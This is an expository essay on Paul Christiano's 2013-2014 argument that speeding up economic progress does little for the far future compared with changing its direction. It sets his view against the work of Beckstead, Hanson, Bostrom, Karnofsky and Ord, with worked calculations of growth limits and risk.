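# Paul Christiano on economic progress and the long-run future

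## The essays and the question they ask

In 2013 and 2014 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote several essays on whether faster economic and technological progress makes the far future better. He concluded that it greatly helps people in the next few centuries but does little for those who live much later. For them, he thought, the kind of progress matters far more than its pace. "Progress" here means growth in a society's wealth, technology and social capabilities, whether or not the result is good. *Speeding up development*, a topic page on the EA Forum, cautions that the word can imply a good result. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

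Christiano came to the subject from mathematics. He represented the United States at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad, took a mathematics degree at MIT, and worked on algorithms and quantum computing at Berkeley. According to *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Ford, 2014), he became interested in rationality as an undergraduate, while choosing a career and thinking about its effect on the world. He also advised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the introduction to *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* (Stafforini, 2014), an interview of 23 March 2014. He finished his doctorate in 2017, then researched AI alignment at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He wrote the essays before that career, and says he could have made the main essay's argument in the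 year 1500.

Christiano published the early essays on his blog, Rational Altruist, which he wrote for people who seek out careful thought and expect it to help them improve the world. One reader found the style clear but emotionless. Christiano replied that he would not trade objectivity for emotion "at the usual exchange rate".

The series opens with Christiano's *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013). Its exact date is uncertain, but it seems to predate *Pressing ethical questions* (27 January 2013), since Christiano called it "the earlier post" when a reader objected to both. On 30 April he published *Astronomical waste*, which takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about the resources humanity loses by developing late. *The value of prosperity*, on how general enrichment affects the world, followed on 7 May, and *Contributing to tech progress* on 26 May. *Taxonomy of change*, also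 from 2013, classifies the changes going on in the world. One reader preferred its classification to the three-part one in the first post but noted that it left out philosophical progress, which Christiano then added. *On progress and prosperity*, published on the EA Forum on 15 October 2014, is the fullest statement of his view.

The question in the first post puzzled people. Christiano asked them to compare today's world with tomorrow's and say how much they would pay, right now, for the change from one to the other. One reader objected that no one ever faces that choice. Christiano answered that the same is true of most questions of the form "how valuable is X?". For example, we can ask what a one per cent larger population would be worth, even though we have no way to add people without changing anything else.

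He had a practical reason for asking. Economic development, population growth, technology and basic science all seemed good to him, but his analysis seemed to imply that they were worth much less than he had thought. If it was right, he would have to reconsider how useful his own scientific work was. Another reader suspected him of assuming his conclusion, that net progress is worth about nothing. Christiano denied this, admitted that he kept explaining the argument badly, and revised the post.

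The clearest version came out of these exchanges. Christiano split the effect of any action on the world into two parts. One is parallel to progress and carries the world further along its existing path, and the other is orthogonal, at right angles to that path. He claimed that for someone who adds up welfare and values it equally whenever it occurs, the orthogonal part will typically have much larger effects.

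The parallel part is about the *rate* of progress, meaning how soon a society reaches a given level of development. The orthogonal part includes its *direction*, meaning which capabilities advance before others. For example, suppose cars, paved roads, driving tests and seat belts had all arrived ten years sooner, in the same order and with the same gaps. That would be a change of rate, and the decades of fast cars without seat belts would also have come ten years sooner. If cars had instead arrived when they did but with seat belts from the start, that would be a change of direction, and those dangerous decades would never have happened in the same form.

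### The argument Christiano opposes

Christiano met the opposing argument in most of his social circles apart from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. He heard it from academics, friends from school, philanthropists and Bay Area engineers. As he states the argument, technological, economic and social progress have gone together with large gains in quality of life and with societies that cope better with their challenges. All else equal, we should expect this to continue, so contributions to progress should be very valuable. He suspected that this reasoning shapes people's views more often than they state it.

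The clause about coping with challenges is important because, if progress had only made people more comfortable, we could learn little from its record about whether civilisation will last or what it will become. A society that also gets better at handling threats seems more likely to survive them, and survival matters to everyone who might live afterwards.

Christiano names Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as someone who has written about the general benefits of progress, and says he agrees with many of Karnofsky's points. A passage on GiveWell's blog makes a careful case for progress. GiveWell doesn't give free markets all the credit for past improvement, much of which it thinks may be due to governments, activists and philanthropy. It also allows that humanity might be safer from global catastrophes if it had never developed at all, but judges that "from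 here" faster development is safer than slower. Growth may help counter climate change through cleaner energy, and military threats through closer economic ties and better security. Because this argument concerns catastrophic risk as well as living standards, Christiano cannot answer it just by pointing out that the far future is long.

### Whose welfare counts

Part of the disagreement is about values. Christiano holds that a future person's welfare is nearly as valuable as that of someone alive now. Because there may be so many future people, he concludes that their collective welfare matters substantially more than ours. He describes this outlook as long-term, aggregative and risk-neutral. "Aggregative" means adding up everyone's welfare, and "risk-neutral" means valuing a gamble at its average payoff, so that a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives counts the same as saving a hundred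 for certain.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended a more exact version in his Rutgers dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He explains the method in an interview, Muehlhauser's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. Divide history into long periods, judge how well things go in each one, and add up the results:

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

A good period adds to the total however late it comes, and what it adds does not depend on how the other periods went.

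Beckstead quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that the Earth may remain inhabitable for at least a billion years. On the crude assumption that every century of that time is worth the same, the next 500 years contain one two-millionth of the total value. Beckstead suggests that an action which makes the future one millionth better, in expectation, has an effect large enough to take seriously. Such an action would be worth a thousand years of civilisation, twice the value of the next five centuries.

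Some people reject this sum. On a strict person-affecting view, we have no reason to bring someone into existence just because they would have a good life, so future generations matter only so far as they matter to people who exist anyway. Others give each additional good period less weight, or cap the total. Beckstead argues against this second group with a thought experiment he calls Our Surprising History. World leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, that an asteroid defence system is worth its cost. Scientists then discover that a large and very happy civilisation once lived in a region of spacetime we cannot reach. If good periods count for less once there have been many of them, the leaders should now care less about the asteroids, which seems absurd. Beckstead admits that every view he tests has some implausible implications. He prefers simple addition because it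 has somewhat fewer of them and they are easier to explain away. That makes it reasonable to lean towards simple addition, though it gives only weak grounds for certainty.

Christiano does not try to establish any of this in the 2014 essay. He separates people who give the far future little moral weight from people who say they share his outlook but still think progress should be the priority. He argues with the second group, who he says are making an empirical error. Someone in the first group could accept everything he says about the distant future and still feel justified in working for economic growth.

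Christiano thinks the argument from progress is correct, and should be a dominant consideration, if we consider only people living over the next 100 years, "and perhaps even the next 500 years". His case depends on distinguishing what is good for those people from what is good for people overall, and he observes that most serious intellectuals would find it unreasonable even to make this distinction. He also hoped that effective altruists would find a better compromise between utilitarianism about the long run and the ordinary idea that decent behaviour makes all our lives go better.

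This helps explain why he calls the disagreement painful. He believed that society badly underestimates how much economic and technological progress improves people's welfare, so in everyday conversation he instinctively defended growth. Yet in this debate he kept ending up on what he calls the anti-progress side. He thought a stranger who heard his position would rationally assume that he had made the usual mistakes about growth.

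His other reason is moral. Plans that substantially slow growth harm people alive today, and harm their children and grandchildren even more. Christiano disliked hurting those around him for a utilitarian end, much as he would dislike hurting them for his own advantage. He was more uncomfortable because he no longer put much weight on the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. He suspected that some of the resistance to arguments like his comes from a wish, which people don't quite notice, to justify ordinary helpful behaviour.

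### Beckstead's three kinds of benefit

Christiano referred readers to Beckstead's thesis for a more developed version of the idea, and noted that the view was already common on LessWrong. He thought people should be quite sceptical of opinions that are popular there and unpopular in the wider world. He made an exception for this one, which he called "unusually solid", but admitted that its unpopularity left him a bit hesitant.

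Beckstead and Christiano were working on the question at the same time. Beckstead thanked Christiano for comments on drafts of a post about the astronomical waste argument. The EA Forum dates the post to 27 May 2013, the day after *Contributing to tech progress* appeared. In the interview with Muehlhauser that July, Beckstead said Christiano's work on prosperity and technological progress was relevant to the practical questions his own thesis had left open.

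Beckstead's main contribution here is to distinguish three types of benefit that an action can have. He starts from what he calls the world's development trajectory, which he suggests picturing as a set of graphs over time. One graph might show how rich people are, another how happy they are, and another how far science has advanced.

*Proximate benefits* are the fairly predictable, fairly short-run benefits we usually have in mind when we help somebody. For example, curing a child's blindness gives the child a better life. The cure may also *speed up development*, because the child grows up to be more productive and the parents have more time, so the country's economy develops very slightly faster. The world then follows the same path sooner. A *trajectory change* alters the path itself. The extreme case is preventing an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or another permanent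 loss of most of humanity's potential, but Beckstead thinks a small, lasting improvement in moral values could count too.

His historical examples make the last two easier to tell apart. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his work mostly made electric light arrive sooner. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote became hard to change once it was in place.

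Speeding up development is the same as raising the rate of progress, but changing the direction of development alters the trajectory only if the consequences last. Seat belts in the first cars would have saved many lives, but it is hard to believe that anyone could tell the difference a thousand years later. A safeguard would alter the trajectory if, for example, it arrived in time to prevent a disaster from which there is no recovery.

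The division also classifies benefits without settling which actions produce them. One good deed can produce all three kinds, and Beckstead says no one knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary good works reach into the far future, or how positive they are. Economic growth might improve the world's trajectory as well as move the world along it. We can't easily tell from its record so far, because we would expect living standards to rise either way.

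## Why faster progress may not make a better far future

In his 2014 essay, Christiano accepts that progress has gone along with better lives. He asks why it has, and whether the same cause will still be at work in the distant future. His argument has five steps:

1. Progress has gone along with better lives in the past, which gives us some reason to expect the same of future progress.
2. That reason loses its force once we know why the two went together, because we can then ask directly whether the cause will continue.
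3. We do know why. Greater capability at one time makes life better at that time, and it also leads to greater capability soon afterwards.
4. Capability can't keep growing for as long as humanity might last, so at some point having more of it now will stop meaning more of it later.
5. Our distant descendants will therefore live on a plateau, where progress has nearly run its course, and their lives will be about equally good whether we got there quickly or slowly.

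An explanation can replace a correlation as the basis for a prediction. Suppose sunflowers in a greenhouse have been taller than those outside every week for eight weeks. If we knew nothing else, we would expect them to stay taller. But if we learn that warmth only speeds up their growth, and that this variety stops at two metres, we would expect both groups to be the same height by September.

Let w(t) be how good life is in year t. If everything happened a century earlier, life in year t would be as good as w(t + 100) instead of w(t). While w is rising, this makes people in every year better off. Once w has levelled off, w(t + 100) equals w(t), so people live no better than they would have otherwise.

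Christiano imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. Life between 1800 and 1900 becomes much more pleasant, since people have railways and anaesthetics from the start. But in the long run all the same things happen a hundred years sooner, with the First World War breaking out in 1814 and the first atomic bombs falling in 1845.

One reader asked why that should matter, since skipping from 1800 to 1900 is an immense gain whatever happens later. Christiano can agree, because he claims only that this gain, which goes to people who live before the plateau, is small next to the welfare of everyone who lives afterwards. (The philosopher Toby Ord has since objected that arriving sooner may also mean more time on the plateau, which could be worth a lot.) Christiano adds that the two views make different predictions only about what happens after progress stops raising the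 quality of life, and no society has reached that point.

### When growth must end

To support the fourth step, Christiano writes that if the economy grew at 1 per cent of its current rate for 1 per cent of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in our galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as modern society. He credits the economist Robin Hanson, but Hanson did a different calculation.

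Hanson (2009), in the blog post *Limits To Growth*, assumed a world of ten billion people whose economy doubles every fifteen years. Over 10,000 years it would double about 667 times, which multiplies it by roughly 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so:

10²⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰ people ÷ 10⁷⁰ atoms = 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom

The figure of 10¹⁴⁰ therefore counts people at today's standard of living. That equals 10¹³⁰ whole present-day economies per atom. Hanson also assumed that growth continues at its full current rate, and for a much shorter time than Christiano describes.

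Christiano's assumptions give a far larger number. The Sun has about five billion years left, and 1 per cent of that is 50 million years. At a hundredth of Hanson's growth rate, the economy doubles every 1,500 years, or about 33,000 times in that period. It therefore grows by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰³⁴, to 10⁹⁹⁶⁴ present-day economies for every atom in the galaxy. Hanson's fifteen-year doubling is rather fast, but a hundredth of 2 per cent a year still gives more than 10⁴²⁰⁰ economies per atom. Christiano got the figure wrong, but the correct one supports his point more strongly. Even at his very slow rate, the economy would reach 10¹⁴⁰ present-day economies per atom after about a million years, a fiftieth of the time he allowed.

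At Hanson's rate, the economy would take about 3,500 years to need just one present-day world economy per atom. At a hundredth of that rate, it would take about 350,000 years. Both periods are short compared with the billion years for which Parfit thought the Earth might remain inhabitable. Spreading into space doesn't help much. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume we could reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually overtakes that. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, drew similar conclusions in *The future of growth* from limits on energy and computation.

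The economist Bryan Caplan objected that economics is about value, not matter. In a good enough virtual reality, everyone could rule a private utopia, and he saw no reason for that kind of growth ever to stop. Hanson asked how much anyone could want such a life. He imagined a person at subsistence level whose well-being rises with the square root of income, so that four times the income is worth twice as much. This person can either take today's average income, which is 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence if every die comes up 1. They should roll the dice, because a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of a well-being of 10⁷⁰ gives an expected well-being of 10, while the square root of 20 is about 4.5. Hanson thought that no experience could be that good for creatures like us. Caplan then described a single person who is a god inside a simulation, and asked why we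 shouldn't call that standard of living infinite. Hanson asked whether this person would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of it.

I find Hanson's reply persuasive about beings with roughly human desires, and less so about minds that someone might design to enjoy far more.

Hanson acknowledged that someone might design creatures with such values. But Christiano's argument can hold however high the plateau is. It requires growth to stop long before humanity does, which the calculations make very likely if humanity lasts for millions of years. It also requires fast and slow histories to end on the same plateau, which calculations about atoms can't show.

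### Wealth and later problems

One objection is that humanity may face dangers that decide its whole future, and that a richer society would handle them better. Christiano first responds, as he does to the other objections he considers, that this argument no longer extrapolates from past progress. We can't infer from science's success in curing diseases how we will fare against a danger we have never met. He still goes on to answer the objection.

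Asteroids, natural changes in climate and the burning out of the stars are slow compared with human activity. Christiano thinks that we create almost every problem that could permanently change human affairs. In 2014 he believed that people barely had the power to ruin their future, except perhaps through climate change or a particularly bad nuclear war, so nearly all the danger lay ahead. Faster progress would help us cope with that danger, but would also bring it closer at almost the same rate.

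Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours developed this contrast in a talk, *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (2016). He calls the optimistic view the "better position" hypothesis, which holds that healthier, richer and better educated people can better deal with whatever comes. He finds this compelling if the main conflict is between people and nature, but much less so if people are the main threat to one another. The Soviet Union industrialised rapidly from the late 1920s to the late 1940s. Millions of people left unproductive farm work, and health and education improved, but the same growth gave Stalin a huge economy and let him build nuclear weapons soon after the United States did.

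Whether speed makes us safer depends on how the risk arises. Suppose a society has to get through a dangerous stretch of development of length D. It develops at rate g and runs a small risk r each year. The crossing takes D/g years, so the total risk is about:

r × D / g

If r is fixed, as with asteroids, doubling the pace of progress halves the total risk. Wiblin notes that the same holds for the years between the invention of nuclear weapons and the discovery of some way to stop people using them. If r rises in proportion to g, which is roughly what Christiano assumes, pace makes no difference. Wiblin suggests that slower growth would be better if risk is proportional to the growth rate, but by this calculation risk would have to rise more than proportionally. This might happen if governments had too little time to prepare for each new technology.

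In the example of 1800 and 1900, skipping a century doesn't shorten the gaps between later developments, so the world spends just as many years with nuclear weapons and no safeguard. Faster growth would shorten that period. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against a one-off jump than against a lasting increase in the growth rate, which could make the world safer or more dangerous. Wiblin also found it hard to come up with an overwhelming argument for either side.

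### Calendar dates and momentum

Each year of progress gained would matter permanently if progress continued until a fixed date, such as 2100, and the level reached by then settled the entire future. Christiano finds this hard to believe, because almost anything that could stop progress depends on what people do and which technologies they have, and would come sooner if we developed faster.

A reader answered that the timing of some events, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions, doesn't depend on our level of technology, and that a rare disaster is almost certain to happen eventually. The reader worried even more about a visit from aliens. Such events do give faster progress some value, and Christiano disputed only how much. He replied that it would take very precise timing for aliens to first arrive in any particular period of 10,000 years, when the relevant timescales are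 hundreds of millions of years or more.

The idea that fast progress makes a society work better is harder to dismiss. Assessing it means separating the effects of being rich from the effects of getting richer. Two countries might reach the same income and technology, one in fifty years and the other in two hundred. Both would have the benefits of wealth itself, such as better schools, when they faced the same new technology. The faster country could have an advantage then only if growing quickly had benefits of its own.

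Some evidence does concern the speed of progress. Wiblin cites Benjamin Friedman, who argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* that people in stagnating economies often become more tribal and less willing to cooperate. Another reader of Christiano's essay cited Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* to show that violence has declined as technology has advanced. Pinker's book is weaker evidence about speed, since the decline could come from wealth, growth or something else that changed along with them.

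Christiano grants that there is some evidence that faster progress makes people nicer, but he considers the argument speculative because it requires working out what would have happened to the same societies at a slower pace. He also thinks wealth is the more plausible cause. He sees little danger of progress stopping permanently, since technology has advanced more or less continuously for about a thousand years, with setbacks but no apparent risk of stalling outside small, isolated populations. This doesn't address Friedman's concern, however, because even a few stagnant decades could do lasting harm if they made people less cooperative just as they acquired a dangerous technology.

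### The earlier confusion on LessWrong

In his 2013 post "How useful is 'Progress'?", Christiano argued that speeding up progress changes how quickly we arrive but not where we are going, and that arriving sooner matters little unless we are in a rush. When a LessWrong reader accused him of assuming his conclusion, he answered that he had made assumptions only about the intrinsic value of the next year's events, which is a separate matter from progress. He admitted that the argument still somehow felt like question-begging.

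The reader had a point, because assuming that the destination is fixed already implies that speed can't change it. The plateau is a reason to believe that the quality of life, at least, will end up the same. But it doesn't show that we will reach the plateau, or that the people living then will have good values.

Another reader asked what Christiano was comparing the difference between today's world and tomorrow's with when he called it insignificant. One person's effect on the world is even smaller, so calling the difference small doesn't help us decide what to do. Christiano replied that he meant small compared with anything that has an appreciable effect on the future. In that reply, he divided an action into a part parallel to progress and a part orthogonal to it.

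Suppose a laboratory develops a vaccine a year early and, in the process, persuades other laboratories to adopt stricter safety rules. The early vaccine is mostly a parallel change, while the rules are an orthogonal one because they put precautions before dangerous research instead of after it. This split doesn't prove that the rules matter more. Christiano's claim that the orthogonal part is typically larger depends on the plateau and on how long the rules last. The claim is also only about size, and a large orthogonal effect could be bad.

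### Karnofsky's case for useful work

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could judge such effects well enough to act on them. On 19 August 2013, he spoke by phone with Christiano, Beckstead, Wiblin and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about "flow-through effects", the indirect, long-run consequences of helping people or making them richer and more capable. The transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), has no speaker labels, but the context usually shows when Karnofsky is talking.

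Christiano opened by saying that people understand very little about the long-run effects of relieving poverty or speeding up technology. He thought GiveWell was doing excellent work and shouldn't make big changes, but he wanted it to give these questions somewhat more attention.

Karnofsky replied that humanity has reached a point where settling other planets no longer sounds crazy, mostly through people who were trying to make something useful, or even just to help themselves. They could not have predicted the result. He concluded that doing a helpful thing very well tends to have good consequences that no one can foresee, and that we should give these effects real weight. GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013) gives a broader version of the argument, which is that quality of life seems to have improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution. GiveWell admitted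 that it had done much less research on the question than it would have liked.

In GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), Karnofsky sharpened the argument by comparing the record of people who took clear opportunities to do good with that of people who acted on uncertain theories about the far future. The first group gave us the steam engine, and he knew of few great successes by the second. But hardly anyone in the past tried to shape the far future in the way Christiano has in mind, so we have little to compare. Beckstead's point about Edison's light bulb also applies to the steam engine, whose inventors may mostly have made industrial society arrive earlier. We can see that this was good for the next two centuries, but we can't tell whether it will be good for people a million years from now.

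Karnofsky also did not expect to drop a promising, neglected cause because of a rough calculation about the world thousands of years from now. He had seen how much cost-effectiveness estimates change when someone looks into the details. Whether he could trust that one option was even one and a half times better mattered more to him than whether it seemed ten or a thousand times better. One comparison had met that standard. He had once favoured American education, but came to prefer helping poor people overseas after studying the statistics, travelling there and talking to many people. He had never reached a firm conclusion from research on how saving children's lives affects birth rates. He therefore wanted to investigate individual causes first and leave their long-run effects until last.

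Another participant, possibly Christiano, told Karnofsky that asking what science does for the world was more like asking what philanthropists can do for science than he supposed, because both take much the same reasoning. The participant thought it made sense to pursue the two questions in parallel, since knowing which changes matter helps us find the ones we can bring about, and vice versa. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell already asked about importance, and that a lot more work on the broadest questions would now teach him only a little, but he would be glad to see someone else try. Wiblin proposed a public experiment, with perhaps half a dozen people working on it for a couple of years, though he thought they would probably produce few concrete recommendations.

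Karnofsky's doubts about evidence do little to weaken the plateau argument, which removes a reason for valuing speed and doesn't require forecasting any particular cause's effects. They are a bigger problem for Christiano's next aim, favouring some kinds of progress over others, because he has to judge which kinds will make the future better, and Karnofsky distrusts those judgements.

The two men disagreed less about speed itself. In a comment on the 2014 post, the writer Brian Tomasik argued that how soon the future arrives matters only if it affects how good the future is. Karnofsky agreed, though he didn't think Bostrom had conclusively proved it. The remaining dispute was over whether making people richer and more capable makes the future better. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Karnofsky later compared the world to a ship, where rowing means going faster and steering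 means choosing a better course. He thought that either could matter most, depending on where the ship is heading and who decides.

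## How much one year of faster progress is worth

Christiano says that a general speed-up does little for the far future, and he quantified this in the comments on his 2014 essay. Replying to the reader who feared asteroids, supervolcanoes and alien visitors, he estimated that together they carry a risk of less than 0.01 per cent a year, and that aliens contribute very little of it. The reader thought the risk was even lower, but denied that 0.01 per cent was small. The reader argued that at that rate, if progress continues for at least a thousand years, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that such a disaster strikes while our level of development still decides whether we survive it.

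The reader's calculation is slightly off. At 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within a thousand years is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, and it passes 10 per cent after 1,054 years. The error does not affect Christiano's reply, because he thought the length of the period was irrelevant.

### One year less of danger

Call the yearly risk h, and suppose that after T years we are advanced enough for these disasters to threaten us no longer. Our chance of getting that far is (1 − h)ᵀ. If we arrive a year earlier, we have one year less to survive, and the chance rises by:

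(1 − h)ᵀ⁻¹ − (1 − h)ᵀ = h(1 − h)ᵀ⁻¹

Our chance of survival rises by a proportion of h/(1 − h), which is almost exactly h for small risks. If T is 1,000 years and h is 0.01 per cent, the chance goes from 90.483 to 90.492 per cent. Christiano compares a year of progress to pausing the natural dangers for a year. He adds that the result is the same if the danger fades gradually, since we skip this year's risk and face the rest as before.

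Christiano slightly overstates the result when he says that the total risk falls by the full yearly risk. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival rises by only 0.0037 percentage points, because we would probably not have survived that long anyway. The proportional gain is still 0.01 per cent, which is the fairer measure because every other way of making this year safer loses the same fraction of its value to later dangers.

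The fossil record suggests that h is smaller than Christiano's ceiling. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 1,000 per century, or about one in 100,000 per year. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, and a typical mammal species lasts 10,000 centuries.

Even someone who worries mainly about these disasters would do better to work on them directly than to promote general growth. Suppose all human progress went 1 per cent faster for a year. We would end the year about three and a half days ahead and save 1 per cent of h. Cutting this year's risk from natural disasters by 1 per cent would save the same amount, but the costs are very different. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Ord suggests that putting the world a full year ahead might take something like a year's work by everyone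 alive. The world spends very little on asteroids and eruptions, so Christiano would be surprised if more money for general progress were the better buy. He also notes that both disasters do their damage by disrupting the climate, so the same preparations would help against either. Aliens are the exception, because it isn't clear how anyone could prepare for them.

The reader was not fully persuaded, replying that people have succeeded in speeding up progress but that there seemed to be no examples of anyone successfully steering it. This is a reasonable worry about attempts to improve the whole course of civilisation, but a much weaker objection to tracking asteroids. The reader also conceded that some specific projects might turn out better than general growth.

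Another reader thought that even the saving of h might shrink over time. In this reader's view, our chance of coping with a shock depends on the logarithm of our resources, so each doubling helps by the same amount. While the economy grows by a steady percentage, an extra year always brings the same improvement. But if growth eventually comes only from spreading through space, resources might increase with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of such growth, another year adds 0.3 per cent to our resources, and after 100,000 years only 0.003 per cent.

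### The resources lost by waiting

Delay has a cost even if no disaster happens. Stars are burning now with nobody to use their energy, and what they give off is gone for good. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom tries to count the lives this energy could have supported. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to have about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, he supposes, each could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Therefore:

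10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10³⁸ people at any one time

If each simulated person lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom also gives an estimate that assumes ten billion ordinary humans around each star. Even then, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

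Bostrom rejects this argument for speed, though he admits it looks overwhelming, and concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

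Christiano makes an exception for the person-affecting view, on which faster progress matters because it could let people alive today share in the benefits, perhaps through treatments that stop ageing. Someone who holds this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

Christiano's April 2013 post expressed the yearly loss as a fraction of the universe's potential value. According to the EA Forum's topic page on astronomical waste, which draws on the post, the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of its potential value each year. Similarly, if a lake has lasted 10,000 years, we wouldn't expect it to lose a tenth of its water this year. This is only a starting expectation, but according to the page, astronomers' observations of the universe's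 expansion and the burning of stars seem to agree with it. An abstract in Stafforini's online catalogue gives the bound both as "1/10 billion" and as 0.0000001, which is one in ten million, but only the first figure fits the argument from the universe's age.

Bostrom's huge number and Christiano's tiny one are compatible. If the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at a time for ten billion years, it could hold about 10⁴⁶ lives of a century each. A year's delay would prevent about 10³⁶ of those lives, or one in ten billion.

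A reader of the 2014 essay pointed out that a civilisation that starts expanding a year earlier will always reach one light year further. At a radius of ten billion light years, that adds only about three parts in ten billion to the volume. When another reader brought up Bostrom's paper, Christiano replied that the whole effect seemed at least a few orders of magnitude smaller than other considerations in favour of faster progress.

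| What arriving a year earlier saves | Share of the future's value | Head start worth as much as a 1% better chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| A year of asteroids, eruptions and other outside threats | less than 1 in 10,000 | more than 100 years |
| A year of unused cosmic resources | about 1 in 10 billion | about 100 million years |

The outside threats matter a million times as much as the wasted starlight if h is at Christiano's upper bound, and still 100,000 times as much if h is at the upper bound Ord takes from the fossil record.

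### An extra year or a lost one

Ord asks how the total value of human history would change if every kind of progress came a year earlier. He plots the value humanity produces each year and measures the area under the curve. The answer depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year earlier.

Suppose, for illustration, that history has only five years left. This year is worth 1, the next two are worth 20 and 60, and the last two are plateau years worth 100 each. The possible totals are:

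- As things stand: 1 + 20 + 60 + 100 + 100 = 281
- A year ahead, with the same end date: 20 + 60 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 380
- A year ahead, with the end a year sooner: 20 + 60 + 100 + 100 = 280

If the end date is fixed, humanity has one less year like the present and one more year on the plateau, a gain of 99. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses a year like the present and gains nothing in return, a loss of 1. In Ord's general formulas, which don't depend on the value of the years in between, an advance is worth its length in years times (final value − present value) when the end date is fixed, and its length times (− present value) when the end date moves with it.

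Christiano had already counted most of what the extra plateau year represents. A year-by-year comparison of the first two lines shows that the advance adds 19 in the first year, 40 in each of the next two, and nothing after that. The total of 99 is the same gain he grants to people who live before the plateau. But he leaves out population size, because he writes about the quality of life, while Ord's curve can also include the number of people alive. If civilisation has spread to billions of worlds, a plateau year could be worth billions of present years, and so could the advance.

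Even then, a longer plateau does not make the advance worth more. If the plateau lasts a million years, each worth 100, the future is worth about 100 million. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a million, about 10,000 times as much as a one-year advance. If "a 1 per cent cut" means removing a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, it is still worth about 1,000 times as much. With a plateau of a billion years, reducing the risk would be worth a thousand times more, while the advance would still be worth 99. Ord draws the same conclusion for a million-year future, in which a year's advance is worth roughly a one-in-a-million improvement in our chance of survival. He thinks that improvement is much easier to achieve than the advance.

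A reader of Ord's 2024 essay pointed him to Christiano's, which Ord didn't recall having read. Ord replied that the likelihood of a plateau shows that existential risk, or some other change of trajectory, matters even more than progress. He said that to conclude progress is as likely to do harm as good, one must also assume that humanity will end and that progress could bring the end closer. He found a plateau plausible but not certain, mainly because we might not survive long enough to reach one.

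Ord is right about what follows from a plateau, but Christiano had not claimed that general progress was harmful. In his 2014 essay, he granted it "a modest positive effect on long-term welfare".

### Whether man-made dangers make speed harmful

Christiano said that faster progress brings on man-made problems at almost the same rate as it improves our ability to solve them. This seems to supply what Ord says is missing, since a catastrophe that comes a year sooner ends history a year sooner.

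It supplies it only in part. Suppose that a future invention has a chance q of destroying us whenever we discover it, and that if we survive, we live on the plateau until the stars burn out. With the values above, a year's advance costs 1 if the invention kills us and gains 99 if it doesn't:

99 × (1 − q) − q = 99 − 100q

The advance is harmful on average only if q is above 99 per cent. Christiano thinks we create nearly all the danger, which is a much weaker claim than saying the danger will almost certainly destroy us.

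The result also depends on how a civilisation that gets past these dangers eventually ends. Ord's possible internal causes include a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, and running out of resources too soon. If one of these would end even a successful civilisation, reaching the plateau earlier also means leaving it earlier, and a year's advance loses 1 in every case. Neither Christiano's argument about man-made catastrophe nor Ord settles this, and Ord stresses that he is not arguing that faster progress is bad. He suggests that the case for it may survive because we don't need much confidence in a fixed end date. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed date is enough to break even, and if they are a hundred times as good, 1 per cent is.

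One of Ord's readers doubted that losing the present year would be bad. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives, this year has negative value and we should be glad to skip it. Ord called this an unusual argument for progress but accepted that it could be correct.

The calculation changes more if skipping a year also means skipping its dangers. Ord uses Bostrom's term *state risk* for danger that builds up year by year, like that from nuclear weapons, and *transition risk* for the danger of taking a particular step, such as making a dangerous discovery. Jumping a year ahead avoids a year of state risk, even if the danger is entirely man-made. In a future worth 100 million, avoiding a one-in-100-million chance of extinction makes up for the lost year. If natural risk were at Christiano's ceiling of one in 10,000 a year, avoiding a year of it would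 be worth 10,000. That is about a hundred times the gain from an extra plateau year, but a hundredth of the value of avoiding a percentage point of extinction risk.

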